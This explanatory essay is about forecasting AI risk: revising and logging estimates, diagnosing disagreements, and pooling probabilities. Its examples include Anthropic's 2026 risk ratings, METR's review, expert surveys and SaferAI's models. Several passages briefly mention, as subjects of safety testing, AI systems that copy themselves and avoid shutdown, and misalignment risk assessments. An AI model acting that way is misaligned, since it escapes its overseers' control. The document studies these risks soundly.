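| April 7 | Very low, but higher than for earlier models | Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview |
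| June | Low, corrected on June 25 to very low | The summary of a system card didn't match its main text |
| August 14 | Low | Anthropic became less certain after the incidents |

In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reported a higher risk than before but described it in the same words. In June, Anthropic (2026) changed the wording to correct a mistake in the summary, but the underlying assessment did not change. Someone who recorded only the wording would have missed the increase in April and seen a decrease in June that hadn't happened.

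The August decision was also disputed, and perhaps close. Anthropic had its Mythos 5 model compare the draft report with internal documents. The Next Web quotes the resulting review, which describes the decision as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. If Anthropic had asked those people for numerical estimates and published the spread, readers could have seen whether they disagreed about the danger or only about which word to use.

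In August, Anthropic also corrected its February rating of the risk that its models would help people obtain known chemical and biological weapons, from "very low but not negligible" to "low". Its filters against biological weapons had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors tested its models, and Anthropic had overlooked these platforms in its February report. Its staff found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company now considered it more likely that other such gaps existed.

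Anthropic's knowledge of the danger in February could change in August, but the danger itself could not. A corrected estimate therefore needs both the date it describes and the date the forecaster made it, for example "low in February 2026, as judged in August 2026".

### Time, evidence or a different question

An estimate can change because time has passed, the forecaster has learned something, or she is answering a different question. A reader who sees only the old and new numbers can't tell why the estimate changed.

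Suppose that on January 1 a forecaster gives a 12% chance that a certain kind of incident will happen during the year. If the hazard rate is constant, the chance of no incident is 88% over the whole year and √0.88, or 93.8%, over half a year. If nothing has happened by July 1, the chance of an incident in the rest of the year is 1 − 0.938 = 6.2%.

| Time left in the year | Probability if nothing has happened yet |
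|---|---|
| 12 months | 12% |
| 9 months | 9.1% |
| 6 months | 6.2% |
| 3 months | 3.1% |
| 1 month | 1.1% |

The chance of an incident in the next 12 months, a period that moves forward each day, is still 12%, so this drop doesn't mean that AI has become safer. A forecaster who leaves her calendar-year estimate at 12% until July has almost doubled the annual risk it implies, perhaps without noticing, because 12% over six months corresponds to 23% over a year.

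She must also consider incidents that have happened but haven't become public. Suppose that an incident in the first half of the year has only a 50% chance of being known by July 1. Then there is a 3.1% chance that one has happened and is still hidden, and a 5.8% chance that none happened in the first half but one will in the second. Dividing the total, 8.9%, by the 96.9% chance of hearing nothing by July 1 gives a revised estimate of 9.2%. With disclosure lags of several months, as in 2026, an estimate should fall much more slowly than the table suggests.

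A period without incidents is also evidence about the hazard rate, though usually weak evidence. Suppose the forecaster began with 12% because she thought the yearly risk was equally likely to be 4% or 20%. Six months with no incident, reported or hidden, are slightly more probable if the risk is 4%, so she should now put the chance of the 20% case at about 48%. This lowers her estimate for a full year only from 12% to 11.6%. Her estimate for the remaining six months drops to about 6%, almost entirely because less time is left.

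The question being forecast can change without anyone intending to mislead. Anthropic (2026) says on its policy updates page that it revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons on May 26 to match the threat more closely. The earlier version covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant groups, according to The Next Web, whereas the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The August report acknowledges that Anthropic's models may help these groups significantly but finds that they do not meet the new threshold. In May, someone forecasting when Anthropic would declare the threshold reached should have changed their estimate to a later date, even though the models were getting more capable.

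thezvi accepts scarce expertise as a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic now considers only that one. A forecaster can avoid the argument about which wording is better by answering both versions on the day of the change. The difference between her two answers is the effect of the new wording.

A hypothetical example shows how to separate the causes of a revision. On January 1, 2027, a forecaster estimates a 12% chance of a cyberattack that causes at least $1 billion in losses during 2027. On July 1, she publishes a revised estimate of 14%.

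| Step | Estimate | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, losses of at least $1 billion | 12% | First estimate |
| July 1, same question, no new evidence | 6.2% | Six months have passed without an attack |
| July 1, same question | 9% | In a test, a new model broke into a well-defended network |
| July 1, losses of at least $500 million | 14% | The forecaster lowered the size threshold |

The forecaster now considers the original attack much more likely per unit of time, since 9% over six months corresponds to about 17% a year. A reader who saw only 12% and 14% would think little had changed.

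### Why revisions should be unpredictable

A forecaster who gives 10% today and expects to give 15% next month should give 15% now, because any reason she has to expect the higher number should already count in today's estimate. People break this rule when they predict that their estimate of AI risk will rise as models improve. If the question runs to 2030, their estimate should already account for the models they expect by then.

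More exactly, today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely she is to hold each. Suppose she puts the probability of an attack at 10% and is waiting for a test of a new model. The model has a 20% chance of passing, which would raise her estimate to 30%, and an 80% chance of failing, which would lower it to 5%. The average is 0.20 × 30% + 0.80 × 5% = 10%.

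Her estimate will probably fall, so an outsider could usually guess the direction correctly. The rule requires only that the many small falls and the few large rises cancel out on average. The same applies to changes caused by the passage of time. By July, the 12% estimate has a 93.8% chance of having fallen to 6.2% and a 6.2% chance of having risen to 100% because an incident has happened. Weighted by their probabilities, these two values average 12%.

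The rule holds only while the question stays the same. Anthropic's February and August ratings covered different models, so the company could have expected the rating to rise without contradicting itself. An estimate for "the next 12 months" covers a different period each day, so it can also rise predictably.

### Testing for too much or too little movement

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned this rule into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). For a series of probabilities p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on, they compare two quantities:

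movement = (p₁ − p₀)² + (p₂ − p₁)² + …

fall in uncertainty = p₀(1 − p₀) − p(1 − p), where p is the last probability in the series.

The expression p(1 − p) measures uncertainty. It is largest, 0.25, at a probability of 50%, and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If tomorrow's probability is on average the same as today's, the average squared change equals the average of tomorrow's p² minus today's p². The expected fall in p(1 − p) is the same difference, because the p terms cancel.

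The model test example confirms this. The expected movement is 0.20 × 0.20² + 0.80 × 0.05² = 0.01. Uncertainty also falls by 0.01, from 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 before the test to an average of 0.20 × 0.21 + 0.80 × 0.0475 = 0.08 after it.

Now take a forecaster whose estimates are 10%, 30%, 10%, 40% and finally 0%, when the deadline passes without the event. Her movement is

0.20² + 0.20² + 0.30² + 0.40² = 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.33.

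Her uncertainty fell by 0.09, to zero, but her estimate moved more than three times as much, as it would if she overreacted to each headline and then changed her mind.

A single path can't prove whether a forecaster is rational, however, because the two quantities have to be equal only on average. Consider a rational forecaster who stays at 10% until the outcome is known. If the event happens, her movement is 0.90² = 0.81, and if it doesn't, her movement is 0.10² = 0.01. Neither is 0.09, but the average is 0.10 × 0.81 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.09. Because the average must be 0.09, a rational forecaster who starts at 10% can show movement of 0.33 or more in at most about 27% of her forecasts.

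Even a large set of forecasts gives only a rough answer. If this forecaster gave 10% on each of 100 independent questions, her average movement would usually be between about 0.04 and 0.14. An average of 0.30 would be strong evidence of overreaction, but 0.12 would not.

Revisions can also be too slow. William Nordhaus proposed a test for this in *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987). He checked whether each revision to a forecast was correlated with the one before, which it shouldn't be if the forecasts are rational. If a forecaster at 10% learns something that justifies 25%, but moves to 15%, then 20%, then 25%, her second and third revisions are predictable from her first.

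The test is to multiply each revision by the previous one and average the products over many questions. Steady steps of five percentage points in the same direction give positive products, a sign that the forecaster is updating too slowly. The sequence 10%, 30%, 10%, 40%, 0% gives only negative products, because each revision reverses the direction of the last. Nordhaus found that economic forecasters' revisions tended to continue in the same direction, as if they were taking in the news a little at a time.

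When applied to incidents, his test needs to include the questions on which the incident happened. As a year passes without an incident, an estimate might fall from 12% to 9.1%, 6.2% and 3.1%. These three revisions look slow because they all go in the same direction, even though each is correct. The occasional jump to 100% balances them, so without those questions the test would wrongly make a good forecaster seem slow to revise.

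Nobody can run either test on Anthropic's published ratings, because they are given in words and the tests need numbers. On its policy updates page, the company says its Risk Reports "quantify risk", but checking whether its revisions are too large or too slow would require a series of numerical estimates for a fixed question.

### Logs with reasons and moving medians

A revision log lists each estimate with its date and the reason for the change. In 2026, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the pace of AI development, published updates of this kind explaining why its forecasters' expected dates had moved. A reader who rejects one of their reasons can discount the part of the revision that depends on it. If a later measurement contradicts a reason, the forecasters know which part to reconsider.

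Metaculus question pages include a chart of the median of users' forecasts over time. The chart is useful because it responds to news within hours and keeps earlier values visible. Users can explain their own forecasts in the comments, but nobody has to give a reason when the median moves.

The median can move when no one has changed their mind. If three users give 5%, 10% and 30%, the median is 10%. If two more join and each give 40%, it rises to 30%. The median can also drift slowly because many users don't return to update old forecasts, so Nordhaus's test might show the group reacting slowly even if every active user reacts at once. A platform could separate these effects by also showing the median change among users who forecast both before and after an event.

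Anthropic's log of changes to its policy comes close to what a log of estimates should look like. Anthropic lists every version since September 2023, marks the edits in most of the recent ones, and gives reasons. In April 2026, for example, it explained that a threshold about "doubling" AI progress meant doubling the growth in AI's abilities, though readers could have taken it to mean doubling the productivity of researchers. A forecaster who had read it the second way could see from the entry that she needed to make a new estimate.

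Anthropic's risk documents also have change logs. Three days after publishing its assessment of Mythos Preview, the company clarified that certain passages discussed only risks from failures similar to those it had found in that model, not all future alignment risks. The clarification narrowed the scope of those passages but didn't change the rating. A similar log records the June correction from "low" to "very low" and the reason for it, so readers can tell whether new evidence prompted the change.

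### When to revise early

Revising estimates on a fixed schedule keeps forecasters from reacting to every headline, but some events should prompt an earlier revision. Anthropic commits to publishing an analysis between its regular reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analyzed. The second is when it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, in which case it has 30 days to publish.

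Both commitments depend on Anthropic's own judgment of what is "significant", and neither covers an incident or a broken safeguard. The 30 days begin when the company reaches its conclusion, not when it starts using the model.

| Reason to revise early | Example from 2026 | Does Anthropic's policy require an early analysis? |
|---|---|---|
| A much more capable model | Mythos Preview | Yes |
| An incident of the kind in question | The disclosures in July | No |
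| A safeguard that did not work | The missing filters on contractor platforms | No, changes in safeguards generally go into the next report |
| A test that no longer distinguishes stronger models | Anthropic's task-based tests | No |
| A new threshold or definition | The new wording for biological weapons | No, but Anthropic must publish the new wording |

The fourth reason to revise an estimate is that a test behind it can no longer detect improvements, which is easy to overlook because nothing dramatic happens. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes Anthropic as being "less confident" in its assessment of an internal model because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. A forecaster who relies on such a test can't count on it to show further gains, so she should widen her range at once, even if she leaves the central estimate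 unchanged.

The forecaster also needs a rule for smaller news. In the cyberattack entry, she was 80% sure that another month of research would leave her estimate between 5% and 20%. She could promise to publish a new estimate immediately if it falls outside that range, and otherwise wait for the next scheduled date. Waiting doesn't make her revisions predictable, as long as she then publishes the number she believes rather than moving only part of the way toward it.

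When she revises an estimate, she should keep the old value beside the new one, with its original date, wording and reasons. This matters most when the old value was wrong. If Anthropic had simply replaced "very low" with "low" in the February report, later readers would have thought "low" was its original judgment, and nobody could have learned from the error. A log entry for that case needs only one line: "Known chemical and biological weapons, February 2026: published as very low but not negligible; restated on August 14, 2026 as low, because the first assessment left out the contractor platforms."

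## Finding out why two estimates differ

Suppose one forecaster publishes 1% and another 20% for what looks like the same risk. They may disagree about AI, or they may have answered different questions. The simplest explanations are worth checking first, because nobody can tell how much two people's outlooks differ until they have answered the same question with the same evidence.

| Check, in this order | How to do it |
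|---|---|
| Do the estimates concern the same event, period and condition? | Write out both resolution criteria and convert one estimate into the other's terms |
| Do they use the same evidence? | Compare information cut-offs and any unpublished sources |
| Did the same method produce them? | Compare the wording, the answer format and the way the organizers averaged the answers |
| Do the forecasters start from different assumptions? | Ask what each believed before seeing the evidence, and what would change their minds |
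| Do their incentives differ? | Ask who gains from a high or a low number, and whether the forecasters answered anonymously |

### Two surveys of AI experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of MIT's survey of 272 experts, which ran in three rounds from September to November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously and see the group's answers and reasons between rounds. The experts gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years without new safeguards. The highest averages were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. LEAP's experts gave an AI-related catastrophe a 1% chance by 2030 even if progress is rapid, which is about a twentieth of those two figures.

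Much of that gap could come from how large an event must be to count as a catastrophe. In LEAP, it must kill more than about 800 million people, whereas the Delphi study requires only a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. Saeri and colleagues make the same point about earlier forecasting tournaments, which set the threshold at 800 million deaths and produced estimates of 0.01–0.35% for 2030.

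LEAP's question about a major harm event, defined as one that causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, is a closer match. The panel's median of 62% by 2050, combined with its expected dates, implies about 15% over five years. If LEAP's experts had answered a question with the Delphi thresholds for deaths and money, their answer should have fallen between that 15% and their figure for a disaster that kills 800 million people. Such a disaster would meet the Delphi thresholds, and a single event that met those thresholds would also meet LEAP's lower one. The size of the event would explain most of the gap if their answer were close to 15%, but very little if it were close to 1%. Their answer would depend on whether they mainly expect huge financial losses or accidents that kill a few dozen people, and the published figures don't show which.

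The Delphi experts also estimated how much harm each risk would cause over five years, so they could reasonably add up many small losses, whereas LEAP asked about a single event. The difference matters for cybercrime, where losses accumulate. LEAP's experts expected losses of $70 billion in 2031 under rapid progress. Two years at that level would exceed $100 billion, even if no single attack caused nearly that much damage.

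Whether those losses count depends on how much of the damage an expert attributes to AI. The Delphi definition covers people "using AI systems" to develop cyber weapons, but doesn't specify how much of the damage must be due to AI. Suppose criminals steal $200 billion over five years and use AI in half of the thefts, but would have managed 90% of those without it. An expert who counts every theft that involved AI gets $100 billion, while one who counts only the losses that wouldn't have happened without AI gets $10 billion, far below the threshold.

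The estimates also assume different conditions. When the Delphi experts assumed that governments and companies would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, their estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks both fell to 12%. LEAP's experts presumably allowed for whatever safeguards they expected when they answered the question about major harm. Their implied 15% lies between the estimates for the two Delphi scenarios, although it covers every kind of AI-driven event and a much lower number of deaths.

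Differences in evidence probably don't explain why LEAP's figures are lower. Its experts answered at least six months after the Delphi panel. Developers had released more capable models by then, which should have raised LEAP's estimates if it had any effect.

The answer format may have raised the Delphi figures. Experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. People who divide points among listed options tend to drift toward equal shares, here 20% each, a bias called partition dependence. An expert who believes a level's probability is 2% but drifts a quarter of the way toward 20% will answer 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 20% = 6.5%. This bias could help explain why none of the 24 risks fell below 5% even with practical safeguards, though the experts may simply have been worried about all of them.

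Formats can have much larger effects than this. A reader's comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* cited a finding that members of the public estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. The Delphi study and LEAP both reported percentages, so this effect doesn't explain the gap between them.

Another difference is that the Delphi study reported means and LEAP reported medians. If seven of ten experts answered 5% and three answered 60%, the median would be 5% but the mean would be 21.5%, which is the Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, so the Delphi medians may well be lower than the means. They have published their data, so anyone can check.

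Finally, the Delphi panel may have attracted people who were already worried. The researchers invited 826 experts directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others joined through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. Members estimated harm only for risks they said they knew well. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that who took part and which risks they rated could both have raised the estimates.

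Who is recruited seems to matter most for extreme events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median expert's probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the median superforecaster's. On LEAP's major harm question, however, superforecasters gave a slightly higher figure than experts.

| Difference | Possible effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| Size of the event | Up to about 15-fold |
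| Assumed safeguards | Up to about 1.8-fold |
| Mean instead of median | About 4-fold in the invented panel of ten |
| Dividing points among five levels | About 3-fold for an expert who believes 2% |
| Recruitment | Little for smaller disasters, perhaps 8-fold for extinction |
| Adding up losses, and attributing them to AI | Unknown, but possibly large for cybercrime |
| Later evidence | Probably none |

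These effects multiplied together would far exceed the twentyfold gap, so they can't all be at full strength. The two panels may hold quite similar views about AI. An organizer could test this by giving each wording to a random half of the same panel.

### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the case for it

People can also agree on an estimate but disagree about whether the evidence supports it. Anthropic's February Risk Report rated the risk from automated research and development as very low. In a review of that section published on May 8, METR (2026) agreed with the rating but found that the report did not adequately support it.

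Anthropic's models had reached the ceiling of most of its tests of independent work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Claude Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

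An employee would choose that answer whether they thought the chance was 1% or 45%. The answer is equally probable under both beliefs (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it gives a reader no reason to favor either one. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

Five of the 16 employees initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed these employees hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic followed up only with employees who gave high answers, which can correct overestimates of the model but not underestimates.

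One of the five participants never answered the question directly, but Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR criticized this as counting a missing answer as a "no". It also prepared a second version of its review, which assumed that Anthropic would correct the claim.

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because Anthropic had asked whether AI could fully automate research. METR pointed out that AI could speed up progress enormously by running all the experiments while people still chose the direction, so the risk could be substantial even if the employees were right about the model.

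METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed largely because of evidence from outside the report, namely its own tests of the model and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. Readers therefore had good reason to doubt the rating in February and to accept it in May. METR's agreement doesn't strengthen the employee survey, because METR gave the survey little weight.

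METR separately rated the reasoning, the information and how much it agreed for each main claim. Other reviewers could do the same, since a single verdict of "agree" would have hidden most of what METR found.

### Direct judgment or a chain of steps

Forecasters with the same evidence can still reach different estimates if one judges the total risk directly and the other calculates it from its parts. SaferAI, an organization that works on measuring AI risk, has built nine models that calculate the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks from its parts. Each multiplies the number of attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack to get the expected yearly damage. To estimate the chance of success, SaferAI divides an attack into steps, such as entering a network and moving from one machine to another.

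For one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, SaferAI asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the factors at several levels of AI ability. It defined these levels by the hardest tasks an AI could complete on two cybersecurity tests. The experts answered, discussed their differences and answered again. Producing the estimates for this one scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

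Small differences in the probability of each step can produce a large difference in the overall probability. If an attacker has an 80% chance of completing each of five steps, given success in the earlier ones, the whole attack has a 33% chance of succeeding. At 90% per step, the chance is 59%.

The great advantage of a model like this is that it can show where experts disagree. Consider three invented experts:

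| Expert | Attacks per year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Product | Direct estimate of yearly damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 10% | $4 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| B | 500 | 2% | $4 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| C | 500 | 10% | $4 million | $200 million | $600 million |

A and B differ only about the chance of success, so a test of attackers' success rates could settle their disagreement. C agrees with A on all three factors, but her total is three times A's. She may expect successful attacks to attract more criminals, which a model with a fixed number of attacks leaves out.

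In a discussion of SaferAI's work, a critic of its approach argued that if experts agree about narrow facts but not about the total, they disagree about the model, and the organizer's choice of model hides the uncertainty. He would rather ask experts directly about the damage, because they can then account for whatever the model omits, such as companies improving their defenses after heavy losses.

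SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who estimate a total directly may each have a different scenario in mind. It cited older research in which breaking a question into parts produced better estimates, but admitted that this finding might not apply to its models. It also acknowledged that its models assume that the factors are independent and that defenses don't change as AI improves.

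Assuming that the number of attacks and the damage per success are independent can cause a large error. Suppose defenses are equally likely to be weak or strong. Weak defenses would lead to 200 attacks and $10 million in damage per success, while strong defenses would lead to 50 attacks and $2 million per success. One attack in ten succeeds in either case. The expected damage is 0.5 × $200 million + 0.5 × $10 million = $105 million. Multiplying the averages, 125 attacks × 10% × $6 million, gives only $75 million, because it ignores that attacks are more frequent when each success does more damage.

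SaferAI cites the precedent of WASH-1400, a 1975 study that introduced systematic probability models to nuclear safety in the United States. The nuclear regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had identified seemingly minor failures as major contributors to accident risk, and SaferAI notes that such failures later led to the Three Mile Island accident. A model can therefore help find weak points even when its total is unreliable. SaferAI has not yet compared its own models with real incidents, and it warns against basing decisions directly on their estimates. It hopes to collect both kinds of estimate in future, which would reveal disagreements like the one between A and C.

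### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned experts

The Forecasting Research Institute examined a deeper disagreement through an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people who were skeptical about existential risk from AI and 11 who were concerned about it. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in the field. The concerned participants were all experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

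All participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as human extinction or a collapse in which the population stays below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Participants read background material, debated online and summarized each other's views on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

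| Median estimate | Skeptics | Concerned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.10% | 25% | 24.9 points |
| At the end | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 points |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimates. The debate achieved less than this suggests, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4. The median concerned participant's probability of a catastrophe was still more than 160 times the median skeptic's.

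Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of the difference. The groups also agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

The two groups' estimates were much closer when the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including very low human well-being and the loss of half the population. The medians were then 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group. This question changed both the period and the event, but the period seems to have mattered a great deal, because the medians were still 1% and 32% when the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity before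 2100, a less extreme event with the original deadline. The groups also differed on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median skeptic's date was 2450, and the median concerned participant's was 2045.

Much of the remaining disagreement seems to come from different starting assumptions. The skeptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they doubted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants gave more weight to the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. Neither side could settle this disagreement with another fact about current AI models.

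The project was small, and its organizers chose people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap shows little about AI experts in general. The lack of a winner is typical. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects and found that the most common result was a deeper understanding of the problem. The study included only scholars who had finished a collaboration, so it may have missed the least successful projects.

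### What a crux is worth

Participants in the institute's project also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would move the two sides closer together. They and the organizers produced about 250 ideas. The organizers turned 33 of these into questions for quick forecasts and four into questions for longer study. Most of the questions had to be answerable by 2030.

One way to judge such a question is by its value of information, which is how much learning the answer is expected to change one person's belief. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of a concerned participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. She thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is her current 25%, as the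 rule for revisions requires.

The value can be calculated from entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Here, p is the probability of catastrophe and ln is the natural logarithm. Entropy is zero when p is 0 or 100%, and largest at 50%. The participant's entropy is 0.562 now and would average 0.533 after she learned the answer to the question. Learning the answer would therefore remove about 5% of her uncertainty on average, whereas knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all of it.

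The institute's matching example is a skeptic whose estimate is 1%. It would rise to 3.37% if an event with a 20% chance happened and fall to 0.41% if it didn't. By the same calculation, learning whether the event happened would remove about 9% of his uncertainty on average. Both results fit the institute's finding that at least half of each group had a question at least 5–10% as informative as a certain answer.

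A dramatic event can be a poor crux. The Forecasting Research Institute describes a participant called Eve, who gave a 3% chance of AI catastrophe and a 15% chance of a cyberattack that would kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030. Her estimate would stay at 3% whether or not the attack happened, so the question had no value for her. A question also has little value if a "yes" would change someone's mind completely but a "no" is almost certain.

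A question can inform both sides without bringing their estimates closer together. Comparing the expected gap after the answer with the current gap shows whether it is likely to. Suppose a concerned expert gives a 60% chance that, by 2030, testers will find an AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown, and a skeptic gives 10%.

| What the testers find | Concerned expert's risk estimate | Skeptic's risk estimate | Gap |
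|---|---|---|---|
| No answer yet | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| Such an AI exists | 30% | 5.5% | 24.5 points |
| No such AI | 5% | 0.5% | 4.5 points |

An outsider who gives the finding a 35% chance, halfway between the two, should expect a gap of 0.35 × 24.5 + 0.65 × 4.5 = 11.5 points. The question is an excellent crux, even though the gap would widen if testers found such an AI.

This crux works because the expert and the skeptic disagree about what the testers will find. Each should expect their own estimate to stay the same on average. So if they gave the finding the same probability, and the expert's estimate stayed above the skeptic's whatever the testers found, the expected gap would equal today's. People who agree about the next few years but disagree about 2100 therefore have few good cruxes to find.

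The best crux in the project, which resembled the invented one, was whether METR or a similar group would find dangerous abilities such as independent replication and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, the Forecasting Research Institute expected the answer to reduce the gap from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, or by about 5%. AI's near-term economic effects and progress in many of its capabilities were weak cruxes, though people often argue about them. The concerned participants' top questions were about research on making AI behave as intended, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power.

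Interviews may produce better questions than participants can find during a debate. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and developed 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the interviewees' views on AI risk. But superforecasters rated even the best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and society responding weakly, as only about 6% as valuable as a definite answer about the risk itself.

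### Aumann's theorem and honest disagreement

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved a theorem that seems to rule out disagreements like these. He showed that if two people have the same prior (the same probabilities before seeing any evidence), revise it rationally, and have common knowledge of their current probabilities for an event, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

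For example, Ana and Ben both start with a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9. Each then sees the result of a different test. Ana's result is six times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is not, which raises her estimate to 40%. Ben's is half as likely if the model is dangerous, which lowers his to about 5%. When they exchange estimates, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. If the two results are independent given whether the model is dangerous, the combined odds are 1 × 6 × ½ to 9, or 1 to 3, so both should now estimate 25%.

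The participants in the institute's project had no such common starting point. Suppose a skeptic starts at 0.1% and a concerned expert at 20%, and both see evidence that is five times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it will not. The skeptic moves to 0.5% and the expert to 56%. They have shared all their evidence and interpreted it the same way, but the gap between their estimates has grown from about 20 percentage points to 55.

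It is debatable whether rational people can have such different priors. If someone learns that she would have started from the opposite assumption had she trained in another field, she has some reason to trust her own assumption less. But neither this nor the theorem gives her a particular number to adopt instead.

The theorem also requires people to reason perfectly and to know that everyone else does. The participants knew each other's estimates, but they could reasonably suspect one another of mistakes. A concerned expert might think the skeptics had underestimated a theoretical argument, while a skeptic might think the expert had spent too long among people who agreed with her. Each would then treat the other's number as weak evidence. The Delphi and LEAP surveys fit Aumann's conditions even less well, because their panels estimated different events and most of the panelists never exchanged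 reasons with one another.

Something like Aumann's mechanism did appear in the project. One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this is most likely because participants would take a change of mind by people they trust as a sign of important new information, though they might also just follow their friends.

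Learning from someone else's estimate also depends on believing that it is honest, so the diagnosis should cover incentives. They belong at the end because a suspicious reader can explain almost any estimate by a hidden motive. The effect of incentives can be hard to judge. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review, but METR published serious criticism and reports that the company redacted nothing. This is good evidence that METR could criticize Anthropic freely in this case, but weaker evidence about company-approved reviews in general, since the public may never see the ones that companies veto. For future reviews, METR wants companies to be able to redact material but not veto publication.

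Organizers can directly measure how some incentives affect experts' answers. The Delphi study collected answers anonymously, which gave experts less reason to protect an employer or a reputation. To measure how much the prospect of being named changes the estimates experts are willing to give, organizers could randomly assign half of them to answer anonymously and half to publish their estimates under their names.

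## Combining estimates or printing them side by side

A publisher who has found out why several estimates differ must still decide whether to combine them or print them all. Combining several people's probabilities for the same event into one is called pooling, and the result can depend heavily on the rule used. Suppose three forecasters put the probability of the same catastrophe, by the same date and under the same conditions, at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The usual rules give pooled estimates from 1% to 3.7%.

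### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

For n forecasters with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the rules are:

mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n

median = the middle answer once they are in order, or the mean of the middle two if n is even

geometric mean of odds: O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), where each oᵢ = pᵢ ÷ (1 − pᵢ). The pooled probability is O ÷ (1 + O).

The mean of the three answers is 11.1% ÷ 3 = 3.7%, and the median is 1%. For the last rule, the odds are 1 to 999, 1 to 99 and 1 to 9. Their product is about 0.00000112 and its cube root is about 0.0104, so the pooled probability is about 1.03%.

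Changing one answer at a time shows how sensitive each rule is.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1% | 1.03% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1% | 0.10% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 50% | 17% | 1% | 2.1% |
| 30%, 50%, 60% | 47% | 50% | 46% |

The rules nearly agree on the moderate probabilities in the last row. This may be why David Seaver found, in experiments in 1978, that the mean and the geometric mean of odds performed about equally well. His result is of little help for rare catastrophes, where the rules produce very different estimates.

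The mean is the right choice if one of the forecasters has the correct theory of how AI will develop and the publisher considers each equally likely to be that person, because the pooled figure is then an ordinary average of conditional estimates. However, the highest answer largely determines the mean when the others are small. In the first row, the 10% answer makes up 90% of the total, so the publisher needs good reason to take the forecaster who gave it seriously.

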